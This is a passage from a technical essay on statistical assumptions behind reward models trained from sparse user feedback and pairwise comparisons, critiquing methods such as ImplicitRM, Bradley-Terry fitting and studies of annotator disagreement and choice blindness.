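| Every satisfied user copies | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| g is constant, and some responses satisfy everyone | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| g is proportional to f, and some responses satisfy everyone | 0.71 | 0.42 |
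| The features determine satisfaction completely | 1.00 | 0.30 |

None of these assumptions is very convincing for chat. Local certainty suits photographs, where the pixels determine whether a picture contains a dog, but two people can read the same answer and disagree about it. Wang and colleagues contrast factual answers with conversation, where people enjoy a reply but rarely copy it. If that happens often, the other three assumptions fail: satisfied users do not all copy, their propensity to copy is not constant, and it does not rise in step with satisfaction.

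The choice can make a large difference. Gerych and colleagues tested their two methods on Adult, a set of census records, after hiding labels in ways that suited one method or the other. When the propensity was an arbitrary function, the classifier based on local certainty misclassified 35% of cases and the one based on the probabilistic gap misclassified 40%. When the propensity was proportional to f and the classes overlapped, the error rates were 75% and 25% respectively. The methods did better on some other datasets even when their assumptions failed, but a developer with a real log can't see the missing labels and so can't tell which case applies.

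Methods that don't guarantee identification can still be useful. In the tests with arbitrary propensities, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis's method usually came second to local certainty at recovering them. Furmańczyk and colleagues tried a very crude rule that sets each propensity halfway between the labelling rate and 1, which for a copy rate of 0.3 gives g = 0.65 and f of about 0.46. To their surprise, it worked "quite well". A default like this can be close to the truth on typical benchmarks, but the developer hasn't learned it from the data.

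Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues similarly write in *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (2025) that existing methods for unevenly labelled positives must either estimate propensities or accept restrictive assumptions. Hao Wang warns in the abstract of *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Implicit Feedback via Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025), which presents an earlier method for recommender systems, that the method's unbiasedness "hinges on the accurate estimation of the class prior", the overall share of positives. The corresponding condition for ImplicitRM covers each kind of response separately.

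### What the experiments test

ImplicitRM performed well in Wang and colleagues' experiments on three public datasets with known labels. HelpSteer has about 37,000 prompt–response pairs with helpfulness scores, UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with responses that GPT-4 scored, and PKU-SafeRLHF has more than 30,000 dialogues rated for the severity of any harm. The researchers split each set of scores at its median to get a yes-or-no Y*, simulated which users would copy, and trained on the simulated copies. They left the test labels intact so they could compare the reward model's estimates with the assumed truth.

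The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average. The naive method treats every uncopied response as unsatisfying.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| IPS | 0.054 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.090 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Best competing method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
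| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

IPS did worse than the naive method on HelpSteer, and the doubly robust estimator did worse on both HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF. The proofs that these corrections are unbiased assume that the developer can see who gave feedback and what it was. The log shows neither when a response isn't copied, and Wang and colleagues also say that these methods need explicit feedback.

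ImplicitRM's gains over the naive method are large partly because the naive method is a weak baseline. The best competitor on each dataset is always a method for PU learning or for noisy labels, and ImplicitRM's R² is between 0.03 and 0.05 higher. ImplicitRM does not have the lowest mean absolute error on any of the three datasets. Its reported root-mean-square error on HelpSteer, 0.292, also looks wrong, since its R² and the other rows of the results imply about 0.386.

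To simulate copying, the researchers set the probability that a user acts to 0.5 raised to the power 1 − Y*. For a yes-or-no preference, this is 1 for satisfied users and 0.5 for dissatisfied ones. They then masked or unmasked positive cases at random until a chosen share, α, of the satisfied users appeared as copies. The 0.5 has no effect on the logged data, since dissatisfied users never copy under the model. Because the masking is random, a satisfied user has the same chance α of copying whatever the response is.

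The simulation makes the "selected completely at random" assumption, under which ordinary PU methods already work. It has no equivalent of the satisfied reader who copies a factual answer but not a conversational one, so it does not test whether ImplicitRM can correct for uneven propensities among satisfied users, the problem that motivated the method.

The ablations are harder to interpret for the same reason. ImplicitRM's R² on the three datasets falls to 0.244, 0.446 and 0.685 without its component for selection bias, and to 0.219, 0.395 and 0.646 without its component for false negatives (satisfied users whom the naive method counts as dissatisfied). Both components clearly help, but the selection-bias component can't be helping by correcting uneven copying among satisfied users, because the simulation has none.

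Part of the gain may come from raising estimates that were too low. Each response in these datasets has one fixed label, so f is close to 0 or 1 for a model that can recognise good answers. Suppose α is 0.25. A perfectly trained naive model gives a satisfying response a score of 0.25. A model that splits the copy rate into two equal factors, f and g, gives it 0.5, which is still wrong but much closer to 1. Both models score unsatisfying responses near 0. The second model would therefore beat the naive one easily without having identified f or g. It is only a conjecture that ImplicitRM's heads behave this way, but it fits the UltraFeedback results, where ImplicitRM's lead over the naive method shrinks from about 0.65 at α = 0.1 to 0.10 at α = 0.9, when the naive method misses few satisfied users.

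The choice of language model doesn't seem to explain the results. The main experiments used a model that other researchers had already trained as a reward model, so its internal representations probably separated good answers from bad ones before ImplicitRM training began. But ImplicitRM also beat the naive method on PKU-SafeRLHF with five general language models from the Qwen3 and LLaMA2 families. With the largest, Qwen3-32B, it raised R² from 0.613 to 0.806.

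Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to fine-tune two small Qwen models on PKU-SafeRLHF for 20 steps of reinforcement learning. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged whether their answers to harmful requests were safe. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, replacing the naive reward model with ImplicitRM raised the safety score from 0.838 to 0.926 on HarmBench, from 0.901 to 0.971 on StrongReject, and from 0.765 to 0.883 on WildGuardMix. The best competing reward models reached 0.906, 0.944 and 0.841. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 also improved on all three benchmarks.

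Like CausalRM's benchmark gains, these are improvements in refusing harmful requests. They provide little evidence about silent users, because the reward model behind them was trained on harm ratings with some of the positives hidden, and no stage used data on what users copied.

Wang and colleagues name two limitations. The first is that they worked only on the training objective, and they suggest that specialised architectures might model preference and propensity better. Such an architecture might well predict copies more accurately, but researchers would still need a reason from outside the data to split a copy rate of 0.3 into one preference value and one propensity value. The second is that they assume a copy always indicates satisfaction, although users misclick. CausalRM addresses this problem with a model of labelling errors.

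## Which assumptions can data refute?

A log can refute an assumption only if the assumption rules out something that the log might contain. For example, a log in which users rated 60% of answers refutes the assumption that they never rate more than half. Ignorability rules out no possible log, because whatever the ratings are, the users who gave no rating could have been just as satisfied as those who rated similar answers.

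The table sorts six assumptions behind the proofs by what the usual logs can do to them.

| Assumption | Can the log refute it? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A single score, plus independent noise, lies behind choices | Yes, if people compare the same items many times | Choices that violate strong stochastic transitivity |
| Positivity | In part | A large group of answers that nobody ever rates |
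| The propensity model is correct | In part | Groups that respond more or less often than the model predicts |
| The noise rate is known | In part | A share of positive labels outside the range that the assumed error rates allow |
| A copy means approval | No | Nothing in a record of copies |
| Ignorability | No | Nothing in a record of who responded and what they answered |

The three partial cases differ in what the log leaves out. For positivity, if users rated none of 10,000 spoken answers, the propensity for spoken answers is almost certainly below 0.03%. But this check works only for groups that the log identifies. Users who give up on the assistant and close the app may never rate anything, and the log doesn't distinguish their answers from those of other users who left no rating.

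If a propensity model predicts that users will rate 4% of coding answers and they rate 16%, the data refute the model. This comparison checks the average response rate for each kind of answer, but not whether pleased and displeased readers of the same answer respond at different rates. When the feedback is copies instead of ratings, the data can't check even the average rate.

Suppose a developer assumes the label noise rates used earlier, with errors from 20% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied ones. The share of positive labels must then lie between 10% and 80% for every kind of response, so a 90% share in a large group of responses would refute the assumption. A 60% share would not refute it, because that share fits both a 71% satisfaction rate with these errors and a 60% satisfaction rate with none.

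A developer who looks only at copies cannot test the claim that a copy means approval. Angry messages after a copy would be evidence against the claim, but the developer would then need an assumption about what the messages mean.

### One log, many satisfaction rates

In the thumbs example, with its 40 thumbs up, 60 thumbs down and 900 silences, suppose satisfied users rate with probability r and dissatisfied users are k times as likely to rate. The 40 thumbs up then stand for 40/r satisfied users, and the 60 thumbs down stand for 60/(kr) dissatisfied ones. The satisfied share is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which simplifies to

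satisfied share = 2k / (2k + 3)

Ignorability means k = 1, which gives the naive share of 40%. Setting k = 3 gives the earlier case, a share of 66.7% with response rates of 6% and 18%. Setting k = 10 gives a share of 87% with response rates of 4.6% and 46%. All three values of k predict the same log. The log rules out only values of k so extreme that one response rate would exceed 100%, and these limits on k give the worst-case bounds.

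The true odds of satisfaction are k times the odds among the ratings. If k is the same for two versions of an assistant, the version with the larger share of thumbs up satisfied a larger share of its users, whatever the value of k. Developers often want only this comparison. But a new version might attract more patient users or change how people feel about the thumb buttons. Either could change k, and developers couldn't detect that change from the ratings.

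### A counterpart with equal fit

The thumbs example is an instance of a general result in statistics. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) shows that for every model in which whether a value is missing depends on the value itself, another model without this dependence fits the observed data exactly as well.

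The construction first fits the original model to the data. It then splits the fitted model into two factors, one for everything observed (including who responded) and one for the missing values given the observed ones. Finally, it replaces the second factor with what ignorability would imply. The fit depends only on the first factor, so it does not change. In the thumbs example, the account with k = 3 implies that about 627 of the 900 silent users were satisfied. Replacing 627 with 360, or 40% of 900, turns it into the account with k = 1.

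Molenberghs and colleagues describe the third step in general terms as drawing the missing values from the original model's overall distribution. Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026) prove in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* that this yields an ignorable model only under an extra condition. In the thumbs example, it would give silent users a satisfaction rate of 66.7% while raters stayed at 40%, so silence would still depend on satisfaction. Drawing from the respondents instead avoids this problem, and Molenberghs and colleagues do so in their formulas for people who drop out of a study. When several variables have irregular gaps, an ignorable model that fits equally well still exists as long as the variables take finitely many values. Morikawa and colleagues credit that result to Robins and Gill (1997).

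Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a survey taken a month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia. It asked 2,074 people whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote. About a quarter replied "don't know" to at least one of these, and the researchers treated those replies as missing. Abstaining counted as a no, so they wanted to estimate the share of people who would turn out and vote yes.

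Four of their models reproduced the observed answers perfectly but gave different estimates of the yes share. The estimate was 74.1% when whether people answered a question depended on their view on that question, and 86.7% when it depended on their view on the other question. The remaining two models gave 76.4% and 81.9%. The ignorable counterparts of all four gave 89.2%, and the actual yes share in the plebiscite was 88.5%.

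Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for using ignorability in the main analysis. It is some support, but it depends on knowing the plebiscite result. With the survey alone, nobody could have ranked the 89.2% estimate above the 74.1% estimate on fit. A good result for "don't know" answers about a vote that most people favoured is also weak evidence about users who ignore a thumb button.

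The theorem does not make every assumption about missing data untestable. When users can answer more than one question, a specific assumption about who answers may restrict what the observable data can look like. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) gives an example with two yes-or-no answers, each of which may be missing. The data have eight free quantities, but one ignorable model for them has only seven parameters, so it cannot fit every possible log.

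Suppose an assistant offers a thumb button and later a one-question survey. The developer assumes that users skip the thumb at random and that answering the survey depends only on whether they left a thumb and which one. If both assumptions hold, people who skipped the thumb but took the survey should be as satisfied, on average, as the developer would predict from people who left a thumb. If they aren't, at least one assumption is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which. Morikawa and colleagues' test has the same limitation because it checks a slightly weaker condition than ignorability together with an assumed distribution for the complete data, such as a bell curve, and a rejection could be due to either.

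### If every preference were visible

Ignorability, the assumption that T and Y* are independent given X, would be hard to test even if a developer could observe all three variables, including the true preference Y* for responses that received no feedback.

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves an impossibility result for conditional independence tests when X is continuous. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every conditionally independent distribution, it also detects any form of real dependence at most 5% of the time, at every sample size. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

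Ignorability is hard to test when X is continuous, because no two responses share exactly the same value. Any apparent link between rating and satisfaction could come from a minute difference in X that affects both. The problem disappears if X takes only a few values. With topic as the only feature, the developer could compare the satisfaction of raters and non-raters among coding answers, then among poetry answers. Text isn't strictly continuous, but few prompts recur word for word, so a reward model that reads the full text is much closer to the continuous case. Interviews with silent users could therefore refute ignorability given the topic, but testing it given the full text would require a further assumption.

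Shah and Peters suggest a conditional independence test that needs only a fairly mild assumption. The test predicts each of the two variables from X by regression and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. It is valid if the regressions become accurate quickly enough as data accumulate. In a chat product, this would mean that rating rates and satisfaction don't vary too erratically with the features. A developer can often judge this assumption better than ignorability.

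### Two equations and three unknowns

Some researchers accept that k is unknown and put a *prior* on it, a distribution that expresses what they believe before seeing the data. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, do this for thumbs ratings of chat assistants. They sort conversations into topics and write down what the log reveals about each one. In the notation above, with q for the satisfied share:

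- the share of responses with a thumbs up is q × r
- the share with a thumbs down is (1 − q) × k × r

That makes two equations in three unknowns, so Morandi and Viswanathan conclude that infinitely many combinations of q, r and k fit each topic equally well.

They measured the consequences by simulation, using 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts with four responses each. They counted a response as satisfying if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10. Clustering software found 18 topics, and they discarded the 49% of responses that belonged to none. The true satisfaction rate was 62.5%. In the main setting, the baseline feedback rate in each topic was between 2% and 12%, and dissatisfied users were between 1 and 10 times as likely to give feedback as satisfied ones.

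The plain average of the ratings was 26.2%, an error of 36 percentage points. Four models with only weak priors had errors of 22 to 33 points. One of them assumed k = 1 in every topic, and another allowed r and k to vary freely. Morandi and Viswanathan's preferred model centres its priors at 7% for r and 2.5 for k. It estimated 54.8%, an error of 8 points, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

They repeated the exercise with the maximum value of k set to 1, 3, 10 and 30. The preferred model's error stayed between 4 and 13 points. The abstract gives the plain average's error as 25 to 43 points across the same range, but the results table lists 2.5, 18, 36 and 43. The 2.5 comes from the setting where satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond. In that setting the preferred model's error was 12.5 points, so the correction made the estimate considerably worse. The model's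 prior on k assumes an imbalance, and they could not have determined from this log that there was none.

So the priors matter a great deal. The weakest part of Morandi and Viswanathan's argument is their claim that an operator can read these priors off any feedback dashboard without labels. A dashboard shows the ratio of thumbs down to thumbs up, which equals k × (1 − q)/q and therefore depends on both response rates and quality. A ratio of 2 could mean that k = 1 and a third of users are satisfied, or that k = 6 and three quarters are.

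They recognise the problem and propose a shortcut of assuming that q is about 50% when choosing the centres of the priors. For a dashboard with 5% thumbs up and 10% thumbs down, this gives r = 10% and k = 2. Substituting those values back into the equations gives a satisfaction rate of 50%, the same figure that was assumed at the start. The same happens for a dashboard with 9% thumbs up and 1% thumbs down, where r = 18% and k = 0.11, and for the thumbs example, where r = 8% and k = 1.5.

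Morandi and Viswanathan reply that their priors are wide enough to absorb the error. They calculate that if the true rate lies between 30% and 70%, a ratio of 2 implies a k between about 0.9 and 4.7, which the prior roughly covers. This is a fair defence of the intervals, which were typically 40 points wide and contained the true rate in all 50 repetitions of the main simulation. But each k in the range corresponds to a different satisfaction rate, and a topic's thumbs can't determine which one is right.

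The simulation also made the method's task easier. The prior on r is centred at 7%, exactly the average of the simulated baseline rates, and the 2.5 for k is not far from the simulated median of about 3.2. Developers don't know these rates for real users.

### An assumption that can fail

Data can refute the assumption that a single score underlies people's choices. Suppose each item has one fixed score, and people compare two scores after adding independent random noise with the same distribution to each. If people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, they must prefer A to C at least 70% of the time. This is because the gap between A's score and C's is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C, and a larger gap means a more lopsided choice. This condition is called *strong stochastic transitivity*, and every model of this form implies it, including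 the Bradley-Terry model.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested the condition on the choices of seven open-weight language models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, judging which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. They compared every pair many times, under four wordings and in both orders.

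Random noise alone produces some violations of transitivity, so the researchers simulated 1,000 sets of choices for comparison. They drew these from a fitted curve in which an item's probability of winning rises with the gap between its average win rate and its opponent's. The real choices violated transitivity significantly more than the simulated ones in nearly all cases. The excess persisted when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. In one example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

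The violations vary widely in size. With wording and order fixed, the typical excess shortfall in the third probability ranged from 0.02 percentage points (Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations) to about 9 points (OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas). With this many repetitions, a test can reject a model that is nearly right, so a single score may still be an adequate summary in some of these cases. The benchmark is also approximate, because it uses gaps in average win rates instead of gaps in the unknown scores.

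Chawla and colleagues call the rejected family "random utility models". Economists also use that term for models in which scores vary together or differ between people, which need not satisfy the condition. Suppose a third of users rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Every user is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward model that gives each answer one score cannot represent these majorities.

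Chawla and colleagues favour an explanation of this type for language models, in which each choice comes from one of several consistent orderings. In most cases, a model with up to five orderings predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ordering. They acknowledge, however, that correlated noise could produce the same pattern, so although the choices refuted the simplest account, they did not show which of the richer ones is true.

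### What a passed test leaves open

Even if the choices had passed, that would not have been positive evidence for a single score. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that failing to reject transitivity may just mean there were too few comparisons to detect a violation. His test instead starts by supposing that transitivity fails, and accepts transitivity only if the data make that failure implausible. It tests weak stochastic transitivity, which says that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Bradley-Terry implies this condition, but so do many models that contradict Bradley-Terry.

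Even conclusive evidence that a single score explains raters' choices would not show what the score measures. Suppose raters favour the longer of two answers, with a probability that is a logistic function of the difference in length. Their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so collecting more comparisons would not reveal a misfit. The fitted score would measure length. Interpreting it as usefulness requires an assumption about the reasons for the raters' choices, which a test of fit cannot check because it only tests whether the model predicts those choices.

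The same gap appears in Morandi and Viswanathan's results. Their model with k = 1 in every topic predicted held-out feedback about as well as their preferred model, and the difference was well within the margin of error. Yet its estimate of satisfaction was off by 26 points, compared with 8 for the preferred model. They sensibly advise developers not to choose between such models by predictive accuracy, because it measures how well a model predicts the feedback, while the goal is to estimate everyone's satisfaction.

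New methods often relax only the assumptions that data can refute. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) rank language models from people's pairwise judgements without relying on the Bradley-Terry model, which they note can give biased rankings when preferences run in cycles. To handle pairs that nobody judged, they still assume positivity and missing at random, which they call "standard assumptions". Missing at random can hold by design if researchers randomly choose which pairs people judge. If visitors to a website decide for themselves whether to vote, missing at random is again an assumption about the people who didn't vote.

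## Do paid pairwise comparisons remove the problem?

Paid comparisons remove the problem of users who give no feedback. A developer picks the prompts and responses, assigns each pair to annotators, and pays them to choose the better response. Everyone who accepts the job answers, so T = 1 for almost every assigned comparison, and the developer doesn't have to guess what silent users thought. If the developer also assigns the pairs at random, ignorability holds by design within the pool of annotators.

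Some selection remains, because researchers discard careless work and paid annotators may differ from the product's users. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which had people judge chatbot answers written with and without memories of them, dropped 151 of 972 judgements for failed attention checks and similar problems. This selection is mild compared with that in a log where 99% of users gave no rating.

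Even when no answers are missing, a developer must still interpret them, and annotators often disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and all three made the same choice for only 57.8% of them. Training a reward model on such data requires assumptions about how people choose and why they differ.

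### Fitting scores when no scores fit

The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

In the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer A to B 50% of the time if the scores are equal and 73% of the time if A's score is higher by 1. The odds of preferring A to B are e raised to the gap in scores, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. The odds are 1.5 and 2.33, and their product is 3.5, so the model requires people to prefer A to C 77.8% of the time. A true rate of 72% would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which requires only 70% here, but it would contradict Bradley-Terry.

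In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what training a Bradley-Terry model recovers when the model is false. They start from the probability that people prefer one response to another, given the prompt. Comparisons identify this probability for every pair that annotators judge, without any score model. They prove that training finds the scores whose implied probabilities are closest to the true ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data.

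If Bradley-Terry is true, one set of scores can match every pair, so it makes no difference how often annotators compare each pair. If it is false, those frequencies determine which pairs the scores fit badly. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score. If they almost never compare C with A, the fit matches the other two pairs and ranks A first. It then predicts that people prefer A to C about 69% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. If B and C are the rarely compared pair instead, the fit ranks C first.

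More data do not remove the error that arises when preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on simulated comparisons of 16 items, increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed Bradley-Terry, and from 10.2 to 6.6 points when they did not. The scores converged on the same target in both cases, and most of the remaining 6.6 points came from the model's form.

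Developers can make Bradley-Terry true by construction. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it holds whenever, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come from two sources that write independently. A developer could arrange this with one good and one bad text generator. The fitted score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the good generator is to write a response than the bad one, so it reflects what people want only if the developer chose the generators well. If the developer instead makes each good response by editing a bad one, the responses are no longer independent and Bradley-Terry may not hold.

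Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that annotators who each follow a Bradley-Terry model, but with different scores, may also not follow any single Bradley-Terry model as a group. With unlimited data, the fitted scores rank responses by how often each one beats an alternative drawn from the dataset, a rule known as the *Borda count*. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on a third response.

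In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half the users give three responses scores of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average score. If the third response makes up 2% of the dataset and the other two share the rest equally, the second response ranks first. Raising the third response's share to 4% moves the first response to the top, though nobody's preferences have changed. They found similar sensitivity when they applied an assumed choice model to 5,101 people's survey answers about buying an electric car.

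### Four explanations for a 70–30 split

Even a perfectly measured preference rate doesn't show why people disagree. If annotators choose the first of two responses 70% of the time, most may always prefer it while a minority always prefer the other, or everyone may waver between the two. Some annotators may have no preference and choose only because the form requires it.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, separate these possibilities. For each person, let m be the probability of strictly preferring the first response minus the probability of strictly preferring the second. They define three quantities:

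- μ, the average of m over all annotators, is the direction of preference.
- τ, the variance of m between annotators, is lasting disagreement.
- α is the average probability of having no strict preference, which covers ties, refusals and answers that a person can't compare.

They assume that people with no strict preference flip a fair coin when forced to choose. The share choosing the first response is then (1 + μ)/2, so a 70–30 split gives μ = 0.4. By their theorem, the values of α and τ compatible with this split are exactly those with α from 0 to 0.6 and τ from 0 to 0.84 − α.

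The limits on α and τ come from short arguments. If a share α of responses express no preference, the rest can raise the average to at most 1 − α. The average is 0.4, so α is at most 0.6. For τ, each person's m² is at most their probability of having a strict preference, so the average of m² is at most 1 − α. That average equals τ + μ² by the definition of variance, and μ² is 0.16, so τ is at most 0.84 − α. Saravanan and colleagues also construct a population for every point inside these limits, so the region is an identified set that more forced choices could not shrink.

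The table gives four populations that all produce a 70–30 split. In each of them, two different annotators disagree 42% of the time.

| Population | α | τ | Same person gives different answers when asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the first response 70% of the time | 0 | 0 | 42% |
| 70% always prefer the first, 30% always prefer the second | 0 | 0.84 | 0% |
| 40% always prefer the first, 60% never have a preference | 0.6 | 0.24 | 30% |
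| Each time, everyone has a 40% chance of preferring the first and a 60% chance of having no preference | 0.6 | 0 | 42% |

Asking the same person twice identifies τ. If we code choosing the first response as +1 and choosing the second as −1, each of a person's two answers has mean m. If the answers are independent once we know the person, their product has mean m². Averaging m² over people gives τ + μ², and forced choices already give μ. Equivalently, τ is twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. In the third row, τ is 2 × (42% − 30%), or 0.24.

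People in the first and last rows change their answers equally often, so repeating questions cannot distinguish the two rows. A "no preference" button can, because 60% of people in the last row would press it and nobody in the first row would. The button identifies α but not τ, so a developer who wants both needs to repeat questions too.

Each remedy relies on assumptions about annotators. Someone who remembers the first answer may repeat it to be consistent. If everyone in the first row did so, the developer would estimate τ as 0.84 and conclude that annotators held firm, opposing views. The button may also change behaviour, since people with a slight preference can use it to avoid deciding. Saravanan and colleagues test their method only on synthetic data that satisfy their assumptions.

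Identifying even μ from forced choices also requires assuming that annotators with no preference choose as if by flipping a fair coin. Suppose 10% of annotators prefer the first response, 30% prefer the second, and 60% have no preference but pick the first because it is longer. The split is again 70–30, although people with a preference favour the second response by three to one. Randomising the order of the responses would cancel a habit of picking the one on the left, but not a habit of picking the longer one.

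Annotators differ in when they call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged 120 pairs of answers and could declare a tie. In 63% of the disagreements between two annotators, one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they usually agreed. A forced choice would have turned the ties into apparent preferences and made some of the disagreement look like a conflict of taste.

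A model can match annotators' choices more often than two annotators agree with each other. If annotators split 70–30 in favor of the first response, two of them agree only 58% of the time, but a model that always picks the first response matches 70% of their choices. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* reports that two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. It treats this rate as a practical upper limit on a model's accuracy and attributes most of its own model's remaining error to ambiguous pairs. But one label from each expert on each pair isn't enough to distinguish ambiguous pairs from pairs on which experts have firm but different views.

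### Who wrote the prompt

Reward models have to score responses that no annotator has judged. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat this as a causal inference problem, in which the prompt and two responses are the treatment and the annotator's choice is the outcome. They list three standard assumptions that together are enough to solve it: consistency, positivity and unconfoundedness. Consistency means that the recorded choice is the one this person would make when shown this pair. Unconfoundedness here means that the choices people would make are unrelated to which pairs they receive. If all three hold, the people who judged a pair prefer the first response as often, on average, as everyone would if shown the same pair.

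Random assignment ensures unconfoundedness, but many projects let annotators write their own prompts, and what people want from an assistant affects what they ask it. HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, has one part judged for helpfulness, in which annotators ask for assistance, and another judged for harmlessness, in which they try to provoke bad behaviour. The data therefore contain no judgements of how helpful people found the answers to provocative prompts.

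Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect by varying ρ, the probability that a prompt's type matches the annotator's objective. The two are unrelated at ρ = 0.5 and always match at ρ = 1, as they do in the original dataset. For the mismatched combinations, they used synthetic labels that other researchers had added. Each training set had 30,000 comparisons, and every reward model received the annotator's objective as well as the text.

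The table shows how often two of the models predicted the right choice on new examples. The basic model takes the objective as an extra input. The adversarial model has a separate output for each objective, and its training penalises internal representations that reveal which objective the annotator had.

| ρ | Basic, mismatched prompts | Adversarial, mismatched prompts | Basic, matched prompts | Adversarial, matched prompts |
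|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 67.6% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 68.4% |

As ρ rises, accuracy on matched prompts increases, while accuracy on mismatched prompts falls towards the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who collected data at ρ = 1 and tested on held-out examples from the same collection would see only matched prompts. They would therefore measure the highest test accuracy for the model that does worst on mismatched prompts.

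The adversarial design helps as long as some mismatched examples remain. At ρ = 0.9, it gains three percentage points on them. At ρ = 1, it does slightly worse than the basic model, because there are no mismatched examples to learn from.

The experiment understates the difficulty in one respect, because Kobalczyk and van der Schaar told their models each annotator's objective. Ignorability therefore still holds at ρ = 1, but positivity fails. A developer could discover this failure by counting prompts of each type, but only if someone had recorded the objectives. The labels are also synthetic and may differ from what real annotators would have chosen.

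Randomly assigning prompts to annotators would make the prompt independent of the annotator's objective, but annotators would then have to guess what a stranger wanted from a question. Having them judge their own questions avoids the guessing but brings back the confounding.

Random assignment also does not separate features that usually occur together in responses. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated preferences from a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They then tested reward models on pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy was 64.5% when the features were uncorrelated in training and 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. The correlation is 0.63 across all of UltraFeedback, the dataset that supplied the responses. Unlimited data would solve this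 problem because no combination of the features is entirely missing, but real datasets are finite.

### Would the same person choose the same response again?

Consistency requires that annotators already have a preference when they start the task, and that they report it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly they hold that preference. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, participants saw the chosen response on a new page and were asked why it was better. On four trials per person, the page secretly showed the rejected response instead. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of the 200 swapped trials (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%). Psychologists call this *choice blindness*, and earlier experiments found it when people chose between photographs of faces.

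This is direct evidence about annotators, but it does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after the choice, when an ordinary annotation system would already have stored the correct label. The page also showed only one response, which made the substitution hard to spot. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, participants reported nothing odd but gave reasons that fitted their original choice. In 21%, their reasons fitted the substitute. Most of the other explanations were too vague to trace to either response. People who write "Good response. I like it" may have a weak preference or may just want to finish the form.

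Testing whether labels are stable requires asking the same question again, which Wu leaves to future work. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small test of this kind, in which ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response 68% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially, so near-identical responses can't explain the changes. However, these repeats can't reveal τ, because participants judged answers to their own questions and no two people saw the same pair.

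The researchers then trained and tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs with a "much better" verdict, which reintroduced selection. The model's 72.8% accuracy is for comparisons in which people had a strong preference, and is little evidence of its accuracy on the ones they found close.

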